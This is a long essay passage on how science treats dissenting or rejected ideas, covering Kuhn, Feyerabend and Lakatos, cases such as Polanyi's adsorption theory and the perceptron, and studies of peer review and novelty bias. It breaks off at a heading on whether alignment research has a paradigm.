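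Kuhn replied that specialists in different subjects may choose different tools, and even criticise one another's choices, while each group practises normal science. Gillies agrees, and says that a real counterexample would need rival paradigms within one subject. Chang offers two possible examples. One is the long competition between particle and wave theories of light, though Gillies follows Kuhn in treating this as one dominant theory replacing another. The other is nineteenth-century chemistry, where Chang has identified five competing systems for working out atoms and molecules.

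Even Kuhn's favourite case was more complicated than he described. He said that nobody took the proposals to amend Newton's law of gravitation very seriously, and that Clairaut vindicated the law by correcting the mathematics. But Clairaut had earlier proposed an amendment himself, as Gillies reports from a paper by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Clairaut wanted to add a term that depended on the inverse fourth power of the distance. In 1770 Leonhard Euler won a prize from the Paris Academy with an essay concluding that Newton's forces could not explain another irregularity in the moon's motion. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained it within Newton's theory in 1787.

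Gillies does not think this weakens Kuhn's account much, because two challenges in about two hundred years leave normal science largely intact. In that period astronomers also discovered Neptune, which they could not have predicted without developing Newton's theory in great detail. Gillies doubts that they would have gained anything by working on alternative theories of mechanics instead. Still, Clairaut and Euler acted reasonably, since they could not have known their amendments would fail, and Gillies concludes that a scientific community should tolerate some dissidents.

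### Why tenacity needs proliferation

Feyerabend credited Kuhn with discovering the importance of tenacity, the advice to keep working on a promising theory despite evidence against it. One of Feyerabend's reasons for tenacity was that scientists can improve a theory until it explains the facts that first seemed to refute it. Another was that experimenters make mistakes, which can take a long time to sort out. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment, which had found no sign of the earth's motion through the ether, his results conflicted with special relativity. Nobody explained them satisfactorily for about twenty-five years.

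A test of one theory usually relies on other theories, which may be out of date. To judge what Copernicus's opponents saw through a telescope, we need a theory of how telescopes and eyes work. Nobody could expect the right optics and physiology to arrive at the same time as the new astronomy. An observation may therefore contradict a new theory only because the theories used to interpret the observation are outdated.

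But a scientist who follows this advice can no longer reject a theory because of awkward facts alone. In Feyerabend's account, rejecting it takes another theory that makes its difficulties more obvious and offers a way to solve them. Tenacity then means sticking with the rival, because it has become the more promising of the two. Scientists therefore also need proliferation, the advice to develop theories that conflict with the accepted one, even when the accepted one is doing well. If they followed tenacity without developing rivals, they would keep the old theory for ever. They also need tenacity to avoid abandoning most rivals too early, because a new theory nearly always has some evidence against it.

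Kuhn had placed tenacity in normal periods and competition in revolutions, but Feyerabend thought both go on all the time. He called them the normal and the philosophical components of science, and allowed that the normal component is almost always much larger. This brings him closer to Kuhn than his tone suggests, since Kuhn also wanted a few scientists to take up new ideas while most carried on as before. But Kuhn thought these few are seldom needed until the paradigm is in trouble, whereas Feyerabend wanted them at work while it still seems to be succeeding.

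Shaw (2018), in *A Pluralism Worth Having*, interprets proliferation and tenacity as advice about which theories to pursue (spend time and money on) rather than which to believe. A physicist who works on a theory that is probably false may still learn something about the accepted one. On this reading, Feyerabend's argument can justify support for unpopular research without giving anyone a reason to accept its conclusions.

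### Lakatos and the missing time limit

Lakatos, a friend of Feyerabend's, tried to say when tenacity stops being reasonable. He proposed that scientists judge research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change something in the "protective belt" of other assumptions around it.

A programme is progressive if such changes lead to new predictions, at least some of which turn out to be right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. A programme is degenerating if the changes only explain away known difficulties. For example, when chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, they accounted for the weight that metals gain in roasting but predicted nothing new.

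Feyerabend liked Lakatos's account better than Kuhn's, but he pointed out that it sets no time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. If Lakatos set a deadline, the programme's defenders could ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a deadline, scientists cannot use his standards to decide when to give up, and Feyerabend called them a "verbal ornament". Kuhn similarly objected in his reply that Lakatos had to supply criteria that scientists could use at the time, not just in hindsight.

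In his 1971 essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", Lakatos accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they are honest about its record. But he added that journal editors should refuse to publish such scientists' papers and that foundations should refuse to fund them. Feyerabend's objection applies here too. If nobody can tell when a programme has failed for good, an editor or funder who cuts it off is guessing about its future. They may have to guess, because money and space are limited, but Lakatos's standards include no rule for when to cut a programme off.

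### What Brownian motion was supposed to show

Feyerabend's main argument for proliferation is that some of the evidence against a theory becomes visible only once there is a rival. A theory may fit the known observations and still conflict with some fact. Scientists who have only this theory may regard the fact as a curiosity or be unable to make the measurements that would reveal the conflict. With a rival theory, they can work out what else to measure and what result to expect. If the result agrees with the rival, the old fact becomes evidence against the accepted theory. If the community had excluded the rival, the accepted theory would have kept its good record because nobody had tested it properly.

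In *Against Method*, first published in 1975, Feyerabend (1993) gives the example he used throughout his career. In the late 1820s the botanist Robert Brown published reports of tiny particles in water that never stop jiggling. According to the second law of thermodynamics, as nineteenth-century physicists understood it, no device can keep drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning it into work. A Brownian particle does this on a minute scale, because the water's heat keeps it moving even though the water resists its motion.

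To show the conflict directly, experimenters would have needed to track the particle's exact path, calculate its changing kinetic energy and the energy it used to overcome the water's resistance, and compare the total with the heat the water lost. Feyerabend argued that the laws of nature prevent anyone from measuring either the path or the heat precisely enough.

The conflict came to light through the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the molecules' collisions should carry a particle. If x is its displacement in one direction during a time t, the average of x² over many trials is

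⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid, a the particle's radius and N the number of molecules in a mole. The formula does not contain the particle's speed, which nobody could measure because its direction changes too often. An experimenter needs only to record where the particle is at regular intervals and check that the average squared displacement doubles when the time doubles. Jean Perrin made such measurements a few years later, and they agreed with Einstein. Physicists now regard the second law as a statistical law, which holds to an excellent approximation for anything large.

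The history is less clear than Feyerabend made it seem. Gillies reports that Feyerabend used the example at least eleven times, by John Preston's count, but never gave a detailed account of the events. The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy had pointed out the conflict with the second law in the late 1880s, long before Einstein's calculation. But Gouy was already thinking in terms of the kinetic theory, so his case shows only that a rival theory can be useful before anyone has worked it out in full. Feyerabend admitted that we do not know whether physicists would have seen the relevance of Brownian motion without the kinetic theory. He guessed that they would have treated it as an oddity, like the strange effects reported by Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist he had assisted in Vienna.

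Gillies accepts the physics but draws a different lesson from it. The physicists who developed the kinetic theory were trying to explain thermodynamics at a deeper level, not to contradict it, and they discovered the conflict along the way. He thinks this supports searching for deeper explanations but gives no reason to invent theories that contradict the accepted one. This is a good objection to proliferation as a deliberate policy. But a community that rejected every theory in conflict with an accepted law would have had to reject the kinetic theory as soon as the conflict appeared, even though the conflict was unintended.

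Scientists can find some anomalies without a rival theory. Astronomers who believed in Newton's theory discovered, by doing normal science well, that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it. Until general relativity, they had no reason to think that the misfit counted against Newton and was not due to, say, an undiscovered planet. The more modest form of Feyerabend's thesis, that a rival often shows which of many small failures matter, therefore has better support than the claim that the failures would otherwise stay hidden.

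### The consistency condition

In *Against Method*, Feyerabend used this argument against what he called the consistency condition, the demand that new theories agree with accepted ones. Newton's theory would have failed this test. Galileo held that falling bodies near the earth accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the acceleration decreases with height. At the top of a hundred-metre tower, the difference is only about three parts in 100,000. Nobody could have measured this at the time, so the known facts supported both theories equally. If scientists had insisted on consistency, they would have rejected Newton's theory merely because Galileo's law was older.

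Feyerabend took seriously one defence of the condition, which is that adopting a new theory takes a lot of work. People have to learn new mathematics, rewrite textbooks and reinterpret experiments. If the new theory explains the facts no better than the old one, this effort is wasted, and researchers would do better to collect more facts. Kuhn made a similar point when he compared changing theories to retooling a factory. Feyerabend replied that this defence rests on the assumption that the important facts are available whether or not anyone develops an alternative, and he thought Brownian motion showed this to be false.

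He also thought that a theory's success can be misleading once it has no serious competitors. Its supporters still debate opponents, but the opponents have to state their case in terms that presuppose the claims they deny, so they seem to be quibbling or misusing words. The theory still has many achievements, but so does any approach that people have worked on for long enough. Nobody can say whether another approach would have achieved more, because nobody has developed one.

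Feyerabend called the opposite policy counterinduction. It means deliberately developing hypotheses that conflict with well-confirmed theories, or even with well-established observations. Few scientists would object in principle to contradicting a theory, but contradicting observations seems perverse, because it is not obvious what we could learn from a hypothesis that does so.

### A stone dropped from a tower

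Feyerabend's main example of a theory that conflicted with plain observation is the Copernican theory, which Galileo defended. Aristotle's followers had a strong argument that the earth does not rotate. If it did, a tower would move east while a stone fell from the top. At the latitude of Pisa the ground would move at about 335 metres a second, so after a three-second fall the stone should land about a kilometre west of the tower, but it lands at the foot.

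Galileo agreed with his opponents about where the stone lands. According to Feyerabend, he identified an assumption so familiar that people did not notice it, that the motion we see is all of a body's real motion. Feyerabend called such assumptions "natural interpretations". Galileo replaced this assumption with the idea that we see only motion we do not share. The stone, the tower and the observer all move east together, so the observer sees only the fall. Galileo also had to explain why the stone keeps moving east after its release, so he introduced a new principle of inertia, according to which a body carried round with the earth keeps circling unless something stops it.

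With these changes, the same observation no longer counted against Copernicus, though it did not support him either, since a stone would land in the same place on a stationary earth. Feyerabend argued that Galileo won people over partly by a trick, presenting the new ideas as things his readers had always known. They already accepted, for example, that a passenger does not notice the motion of objects travelling on the same ship. Galileo also relied on the telescope, but the early ones gave blurred and contradictory pictures of the sky, and he had no adequate theory to show why anyone should trust them.

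Feyerabend concluded that Copernicus's theory survived only because people broke what they then understood to be the rules of good reasoning. One can accept much of the story without accepting that conclusion. People could test Galileo's assumptions about motion on a moving ship, and in 1640 Pierre Gassendi had weights dropped from the mast of a fast-moving galley, and they landed at its foot. The example shows that an observation can seem to refute a theory because of an unexamined assumption, which a rival theory can bring to light. But it doesn't justify continuing to ignore contrary evidence after scientists have had time to test the new assumptions.

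### What "anything goes" means

The slogan "anything goes" made *Against Method* famous. Feyerabend meant that for every rule of method, however sensible, scientists have sometimes made progress by breaking it. Anyone who still insists on a rule without exceptions is therefore left with an empty one, like "anything goes". Many readers took the slogan to mean that every idea is as good as any other, but in a later preface Feyerabend denied that it was a principle he held and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history".

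It follows that every rule has limits, but not that rules are useless. Feyerabend also said he did not want to replace induction with counterinduction, or one set of general rules with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* dates this position to December 1967, when he broke with the school of Karl Popper, the philosopher who had taught him that scientists should expose their theories to severe tests.

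In his letters to Kuhn, which belong to his earlier period, Feyerabend defended several general rules. As Chang shows, he wanted scientists to keep their theories testable and to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which are changes made only to save a theory from a particular failure. He even wanted to exclude some views as "interesting fairy tales". The later Feyerabend would not exclude even these. In *Against Method* he was willing to take alternatives from ancient myths, discarded theories and "the fantasies of cranks". He pointed out that the idea of a moving earth had been discarded before Copernicus revived it. Kuhn saw nothing wrong with this long neglect, but Feyerabend thought it showed that scientists often drop theories before their strengths can become clear.

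Feyerabend also applied the argument to funding. A funder who rejects a project because its methods are unscientific assumes that the sciences succeed because they share a method, and Feyerabend denied that they share one. He compared scientists to architects, whose buildings can be judged only when they are finished. He was even willing to let governments force rival views on a profession. He praised the Chinese Communist Party for reviving traditional medicine in the 1950s, although he conceded, with Lysenko in mind, that such interference can go wrong. These arguments give a funder reason not to reject a proposal merely because it looks strange, but they don't help a funder choose among a hundred strange proposals when there is money for only three.

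### The crank and the respectable thinker

In "Realism and Instrumentalism", a 1964 paper he wrote before his break with Popper, Feyerabend argued that a crank and a respectable thinker may start from exactly the same idea, and that the difference between them lies in what they do next.

A crank is usually content to defend an idea in its original, undeveloped form. He does not test it against the cases that seem to favour his opponents, and he may not admit that these are a problem. A respectable thinker knows the objections and the general state of knowledge in the field, and works on the idea in detail to see whether it can cope with them.

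Feyerabend's example was someone who wants to give Aristotle's physics another chance. If this person merely asserts that Aristotle was right, without developing a new theory of motion or knowing the difficulties it would face, nobody needs to take an interest. But if they try to adapt Aristotle to modern astronomy and physics, and make new suggestions about old problems, other scientists should be grateful for the unusual ideas and should not try to stop the work in advance.

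This is compatible with the later remark about the fantasies of cranks. Scientists may borrow a good idea from anywhere, even from someone who does nothing with it, but anyone who wants scientists to take an idea seriously has to do the further work. The criterion is also stricter than Feyerabend's reputation suggests. Being original or having been ignored doesn't count toward meeting it, and a person can fail it while holding a view that later turns out to be true.

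It does have a weakness, because the further work takes time and may require equipment or collaborators. A proposal can therefore remain undeveloped either because its author is a crank or because nobody would pay for the next step, and a reader who sees only the result may not be able to tell which.

### Single-minded schools in a plural science

Chang argues that Feyerabend disagreed with Kuhn less than he claimed. In the 1970s Feyerabend came to defend the right of communities to keep their own traditions, and many communities, including most scientific ones, are convinced that theirs is the only correct approach. When he wrote the letters, he could have replied that these communities were making their theories harder to test. By 1975 he could no longer assume that everyone ought to value testing above other things, so he had to leave such communities alone. Kuhn's explanation of how revolutions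 happen required competing theories, so it also required a source for them.

Chang's solution is to separate what is good for a school from what is good for the whole field. Members of one school can concentrate on a single approach, train their students in it, ignore everybody else, and still get all the benefits that Kuhn ascribed to normal science. For this they need "protection and autonomy, not dominance over a whole field of science". In what Chang calls tolerant pluralism, several such schools work side by side and none may suppress the others. Kuhn would have to give up only the claim that all serious scientists in a field should share one paradigm.

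Chang prefers interactive pluralism, a more demanding arrangement in which the schools also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine their methods. Members of a school may think their own approach is superior, as long as they still consider the others worth talking to. Feyerabend had mostly imagined rivals as critics, and Chang thinks they can also be useful collaborators. Either arrangement requires somebody to divide resources among the schools. Chang does not propose a method for this, and remarks only that democracies already make such decisions "imperfectly yet reasonably".

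## How often does science reject work that later proves right?

Nobody knows how often science rejects work that later proves right. People who defend a neglected idea usually point to famous cases. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors disinfect their hands, and many of his colleagues refused to believe that their hands had caused the deaths.

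These stories are true, but they come from a biased sample. Historians write about rejected ideas that later proved right, and almost everyone forgets the ones that didn't. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist Feyerabend had assisted in Vienna, insisted for decades that he had measured electric charges smaller than the electron's. Other physicists did not believe him and still don't, and few people now know his name. Because of this survivorship bias, anyone who counts only the cases they have heard of will conclude that experts are usually wrong about outsiders.

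The sample is also biased the other way because, as with Kuhn's anomalies, it omits correct ideas that nobody ever revived. We therefore cannot use famous cases to estimate how often science rejects correct work, but they can show how work gets rejected and what it takes to reverse a rejection.

### A chemist who defended his own rejection

Charcoal in a gas mask works by adsorption, which means that gas collects on the surface of a solid. Between 1914 and 1916 Michael Polanyi, a young Hungarian chemist, proposed that the solid attracts gas molecules from some distance away and squeezes them into a thick layer. At the outer edge of the layer, the attraction must just supply the work needed to compress the gas from its ordinary pressure p to the pressure pₛ at which it turns liquid. For one mole of gas at temperature T, this work is

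ε = RT ln(pₛ/p),

where R is the gas constant. Polanyi assumed that the attraction at a given distance does not change with temperature. An experimenter could then measure adsorption at one temperature and calculate it for others, and the calculations agreed well with the measurements.

Irving Langmuir, an American chemist, soon offered a rival explanation of adsorption, in which short-range chemical forces hold a single layer of molecules to the surface. Physicists had also come to believe that the forces between atoms are electrical, and no electrical force they knew of could act in the way Polanyi's theory required. In the early 1920s Fritz Haber, who ran a leading chemistry institute in Berlin, invited Polanyi to present the theory to an audience that included Einstein. Haber and Einstein thought he had disregarded what was known about the structure of matter. Polanyi later wrote that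 he survived the occasion professionally "only by the skin of my teeth".

In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that neutral atoms do attract one another, with a force much like the one Polanyi had assumed. They published a paper together that year, but it had little effect because most chemists considered the matter settled. As a professor in Manchester, Polanyi did not teach his own theory, since external examiners would have expected his students to know the accepted one. The theory recovered slowly, partly because Mikhail Dubinin in Moscow developed it from the 1940s into a successful account of porous carbons. Langmuir's theory, which had won, was not false either, since chemists still use it for single layers and use Dubinin's version for porous carbons.

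Polanyi told the story in *Science* in 1963 and said he did not think scientists could have avoided the mistake. He argued that they need a shared view of the world and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they cannot say why. Kuhn had recently defended resistance on similar grounds, but Polanyi had suffered from it himself. He asked only that scientists admit that dissent is "fraught with grave risks to the dissenter". He also acknowledged that he would never have developed the theory if he had known more physics, because the objections, though wrong, would have stopped him.

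His testimony is persuasive because it went against his own interest. But Polanyi had meanwhile become known for his work on crystals and the speed of chemical reactions. A chemist who had worked only on the adsorption theory might have had to leave the profession, and would not have been asked to write about it for *Science*.

### Neural networks before they worked

A neural network consists of simple connected units whose connections change as it learns. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described one he called the perceptron. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After each wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. If some set of weights gives the right answer every time, the rule will eventually find such a set. The US Navy paid for much of the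 work, and newspapers reported that the Navy expected later versions of the machine to walk, talk and be conscious.

For some tasks, no such weights exist. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should output "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. Then each weight must exceed the threshold, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. The output must be "no" when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1.

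In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results. For example, a perceptron can tell whether a picture contains an odd number of dots only if at least one of its units takes input from the whole picture. Networks with an additional middle layer of units can overcome such limits, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train that layer. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they were badly wrong in guessing that research on these networks would prove "sterile".

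Most AI researchers spent the 1970s on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Paul Werbos worked out a way to train neural networks with several layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. The method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, but other methods usually did better than neural networks until 2012. That year, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a photograph-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. All the leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks.

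Several groups had given up on neural networks before Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969, because they could not train more than one layer. People usually blame the book for the delay, but the sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputed this in a 1996 article. According to Olazaran, the belief that the book had shown neural networks to be hopeless developed alongside symbolic AI and helped to justify that approach's hold on money and positions. Researchers rewrote the history again when neural networks revived in the 1980s.

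Papert wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert, that the story sounded like a fairy tale. He conceded that there had been some hostility behind the book, partly because he and Minsky thought neural networks were using up money and effort that belonged elsewhere. But the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was already spending more on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt, according to Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research director cited in KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an online history that draws on Olazaran. The approach also lost its best-known advocate when Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

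The remaining explanation is that the computers were too slow. A commenter under *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that useful networks could not have arrived twenty years earlier because special hardware for them would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. An ordinary computer saves silicon by reusing one small processor. The winning network of 2012 supports this, because it needed more computing than any funder could have bought in 1970. It had 60 million weights, and its builders trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures for five or six days, using two graphics processors.

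The delay probably had different causes before and after 1986. Lack of money and a bad reputation explain the first part well, since Werbos had a training method by 1974 and demonstrating one on small problems takes little computing. With more people in the field, somebody would probably have noticed his method sooner. After 1986 researchers had the method and still could not beat their rivals, which suggests that slow computers and a shortage of data were holding them back. A funder who turned Rosenblatt down in 1970 would have been right that the work would not pay off within ten years, but wrong to expect the same over fifty. Polanyi's critics have less of an excuse, because his theory already fitted the measurements.

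### Planck's remark and the death of stars

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up", not because it persuades them. If he was right, older scientists should accept new theories more slowly than younger ones. Researchers have tested this several times and found little support for it. In 1978, for instance, David Hull and two colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether British scientists of Darwin's time accepted evolution.

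Planck may have been right, though, about how powerful scientists affect everyone around them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half were 61 or younger when they died. They used the subject keywords of each scientist's last papers to identify 3,076 small subfields, and compared these with 31,142 subfields of similarly eminent scientists who had not died.

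After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. People who had never worked with the star published about 9 per cent more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. Most of these people came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main questions but cited different and more recent literature. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

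The stars had not obviously kept outsiders out. Fewer than 1 per cent of the stars had sat on the panels that award government grants, and few seem to have edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist. After a star's death, fewer newcomers entered subfields where the star's co-authors sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, though many of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

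This is good evidence that a dominant figure can delay new approaches, because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a field. It is not evidence that the stars were wrong. The newcomers published correspondingly less in their previous fields, so science as a whole gained no papers. Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions and warned that other sciences may work differently, particularly those that depend on expensive shared equipment.

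### Do judges mark down novelty?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with real grant applications at an American medical school. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned proposals to 142 researchers, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of pairs of its medical subject terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. Judges gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals.

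The judges also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which counts against the view that experts mainly protect their own kind of work. Perhaps specialists notice more faults in what they know best. Random assignment makes the results fairly convincing for this one competition, but they don't show whether the judges were mistaken. Highly novel projects may fail more often, and nobody tested this by funding all the proposals.

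*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measures the novelty of published papers by counting the pairs of journals in a paper's reference list that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counts for more if the two journals are rarely cited alongside the same third journals, since such a combination is harder to think of. One example in the study is a 2001 paper that showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells, and led other researchers to try the drug against cancer. It cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of these were new.

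Wang, Veugelers and Stephan applied their measure of novelty to about a million papers from 2001 and followed the citations for 14 years. Their earlier summary (2016) reported that only 11 per cent of papers made any new combination. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 per cent of its field. The odds that such a paper would be among the most-cited 1 per cent were 40 per cent higher than for a comparable paper with no new combinations. In the first three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to pull ahead. The extra citations came mostly from other fields. Highly novel papers had also appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) was 18 per cent lower.

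An employer or funder who counts only two or three years of citations will therefore undervalue novel work. It is less clear whether journals discriminate against it, since Wang and colleagues studied only published papers. *The Right Job and the Job Right*, a 2019 study that measured novelty differently, found the opposite, that novel papers tend to appear in the top journals. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article about incentives in social psychology, cites research on 49 journals which found that more novel submissions were more likely to be accepted, and that editors favoured novelty beyond what their reviewers recommended. That research has the advantage of including rejected papers.

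People may disagree partly because they have different degrees of novelty in mind. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), an analysis of 17.9 million papers, found that the most influential ones mostly combine earlier work in very conventional ways but include a few unusual combinations. Such papers were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. An editor may like a surprising result in a familiar form and still see no value in an entirely unfamiliar proposal. The studies provide little evidence about entirely unfamiliar proposals, which are rare among published papers.

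### What became of rejected papers

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and the *Lancet*. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) summarises the results, which appeared in full in 2015. The journals accepted 62 manuscripts and rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

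The editors and reviewers could usually tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but they rejected the most influential. Some of the 14 may have been better suited to a specialist journal, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake. The editors also rejected many more papers than they accepted, so even fairly good judges would have rejected several that later succeeded.

Other researchers have confirmed that reviewers' opinions help predict how often a paper will be cited. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a 2018 study, found that papers which had been rejected elsewhere gained on average 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Because this compares papers within the same journal, the gap is not explained by rejected papers ending up in journals that fewer people read. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna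 looked at papers that top economics journals had rejected and found that those with better reviews still received more citations, as Clancy describes in *What does peer review know?*

The information is weak, though. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a synthesis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and the organisers estimated that repeating the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

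Reviewers at the most selective journals see only a minority of submissions. Researchers at Vermont and Colorado analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. According to the University of Vermont, editors rejected about 80 per cent of submissions to *Science* and over 70 per cent of those to *Science Advances* without sending them to reviewers. The journals accepted 11.6 per cent of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 per cent from the least prestigious. The researchers could not assess the papers themselves, so better work may account for some of this gap. But reviewed papers from elite institutions were rejected more often, which suggests that editors had given some of them the benefit of the doubt.

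AI now writes some of the reviews as well. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in late 2025 that AI had written 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another big machine-learning conference. The estimate does not show whether AI reviewers are harder on unusual papers than human reviewers are.

### How a worse theory can hold on

A slow and unreliable system might still reach the right answer eventually. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a shortage of experiments delays the rejection of bad theories but does not prevent it. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) built a mathematical model in which Friedman's claim holds only if scientists are unbiased.

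In the model, a field has two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their teacher's paradigm for life. A randomly picked tenured scientist decides whether each student gets tenure, and those denied it leave the field.

Unbiased evaluators would reject a fraction α of candidates from the better paradigm and a larger fraction, 1 − β, of those from the worse one, because a better paradigm tends to lead to better research. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the field's power, by analogy with the power of a statistical test to reject a false hypothesis. They then add a bias of size ε in favour of one's own side. Evaluators from the worse paradigm reject better-paradigm candidates with probability (1 + ε)α and accept worse-paradigm candidates with probability (1 + ε)β. Evaluators from the better paradigm are equally biased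 towards their own side, so their probabilities are (1 − ε)α and (1 − ε)β.

The worse paradigm can win if

1 − β < α + ε/(1 + ε).

That is, the tests have to be weak compared with the bias. Whether the worse paradigm does win then depends on how many scientists hold the better one at the start. It wins if their share is below

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)].

Suppose that unbiased evaluators would reject 40 per cent of better-paradigm candidates and 50 per cent of the others, and that the bias is 0.2. The condition holds, since 0.5 is less than 0.4 + 0.167, and σ* comes to about 22 per cent. The candidates' chances of tenure then depend on who is judging them:

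| Share of evaluators who hold the better paradigm | Chance of tenure, better paradigm | Chance of tenure, worse paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 58% |
| 22% | 56% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |

If only 10 per cent of evaluators hold the better paradigm, its students are accepted less often than their rivals, even though the students' research is better on average. The paradigm's share of the field shrinks, which lowers the next generation's chances further, and eventually it disappears. The outcome changes if better experiments let unbiased evaluators reject 70 per cent of worse-paradigm candidates. With the same bias and the same 10 per cent of evaluators, candidates from the better paradigm then have a 54 per cent chance of acceptance, compared with 35 per cent for those from the worse one, and the better paradigm takes over. Without bias, it would always win, though slowly if the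 tests were weak.

Good tests help only if careers depend on them. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled later and found 76 per cent more deaths among the first group. Some decades later John Hughes Bennett reported no deaths among 105 patients he had treated without bleeding in Edinburgh, where more than a third had died when bleeding was standard. These results gave doctors a strong reason to look further, though they did not come from randomised trials. Yet a leading medical textbook still recommended local bloodletting for some patients in 1942. Akerlof and Michaillat explain that young doctors advanced by showing they could carry out the accepted treatments, and nobody asked whether the treatments worked.

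The model leaves out that scientists change their minds, as most chemists did about phlogiston within roughly a decade, and that people who fail in one department or country can try another. The bias towards one's own side is also less certain than the model requires. Boudreau and colleagues found that judges were harsher on work close to their own, although two people can study the same topic within different paradigms. The historical examples are all theories that eventually lost, so they illustrate long delays better than permanent failure. The model does show that permanent failure is possible even if nobody is fraudulent or stupid and the worse side is no more biased than the better one.

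### Why nobody can give a rate

The best-supported findings are about delay and, at least in grant review, a penalty for novelty. Estimating the share of rejected ideas that were right would require a representative sample of rejected ideas and a way to find out whether each was right, and neither exists. Of the 946 manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected, 189 were not found in any other journal, and nobody has checked whether they were correct. Rejected grant proposals are even harder to check, because the projects usually produce no results. Many other ideas never become a manuscript or a proposal.

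Most of the studies also measure success by citations. A citation shows that another researcher found a paper useful or felt obliged to mention it, so a false theory with many followers can be cited often. In a field like the one Akerlof and Michaillat describe, the worse paradigm would be cited more. A funder could learn more by funding a few rejected proposals chosen at random and comparing their results with those of the proposals its reviewers preferred.

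## Does alignment research have a paradigm that could exclude anything?

Kuhn's explanation of neglect works only for a field that has a paradigm, and alignment researchers usually call theirs pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the agent foundations group Dovetail, gives the common view that researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods for solving them.

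### What people mean by the word

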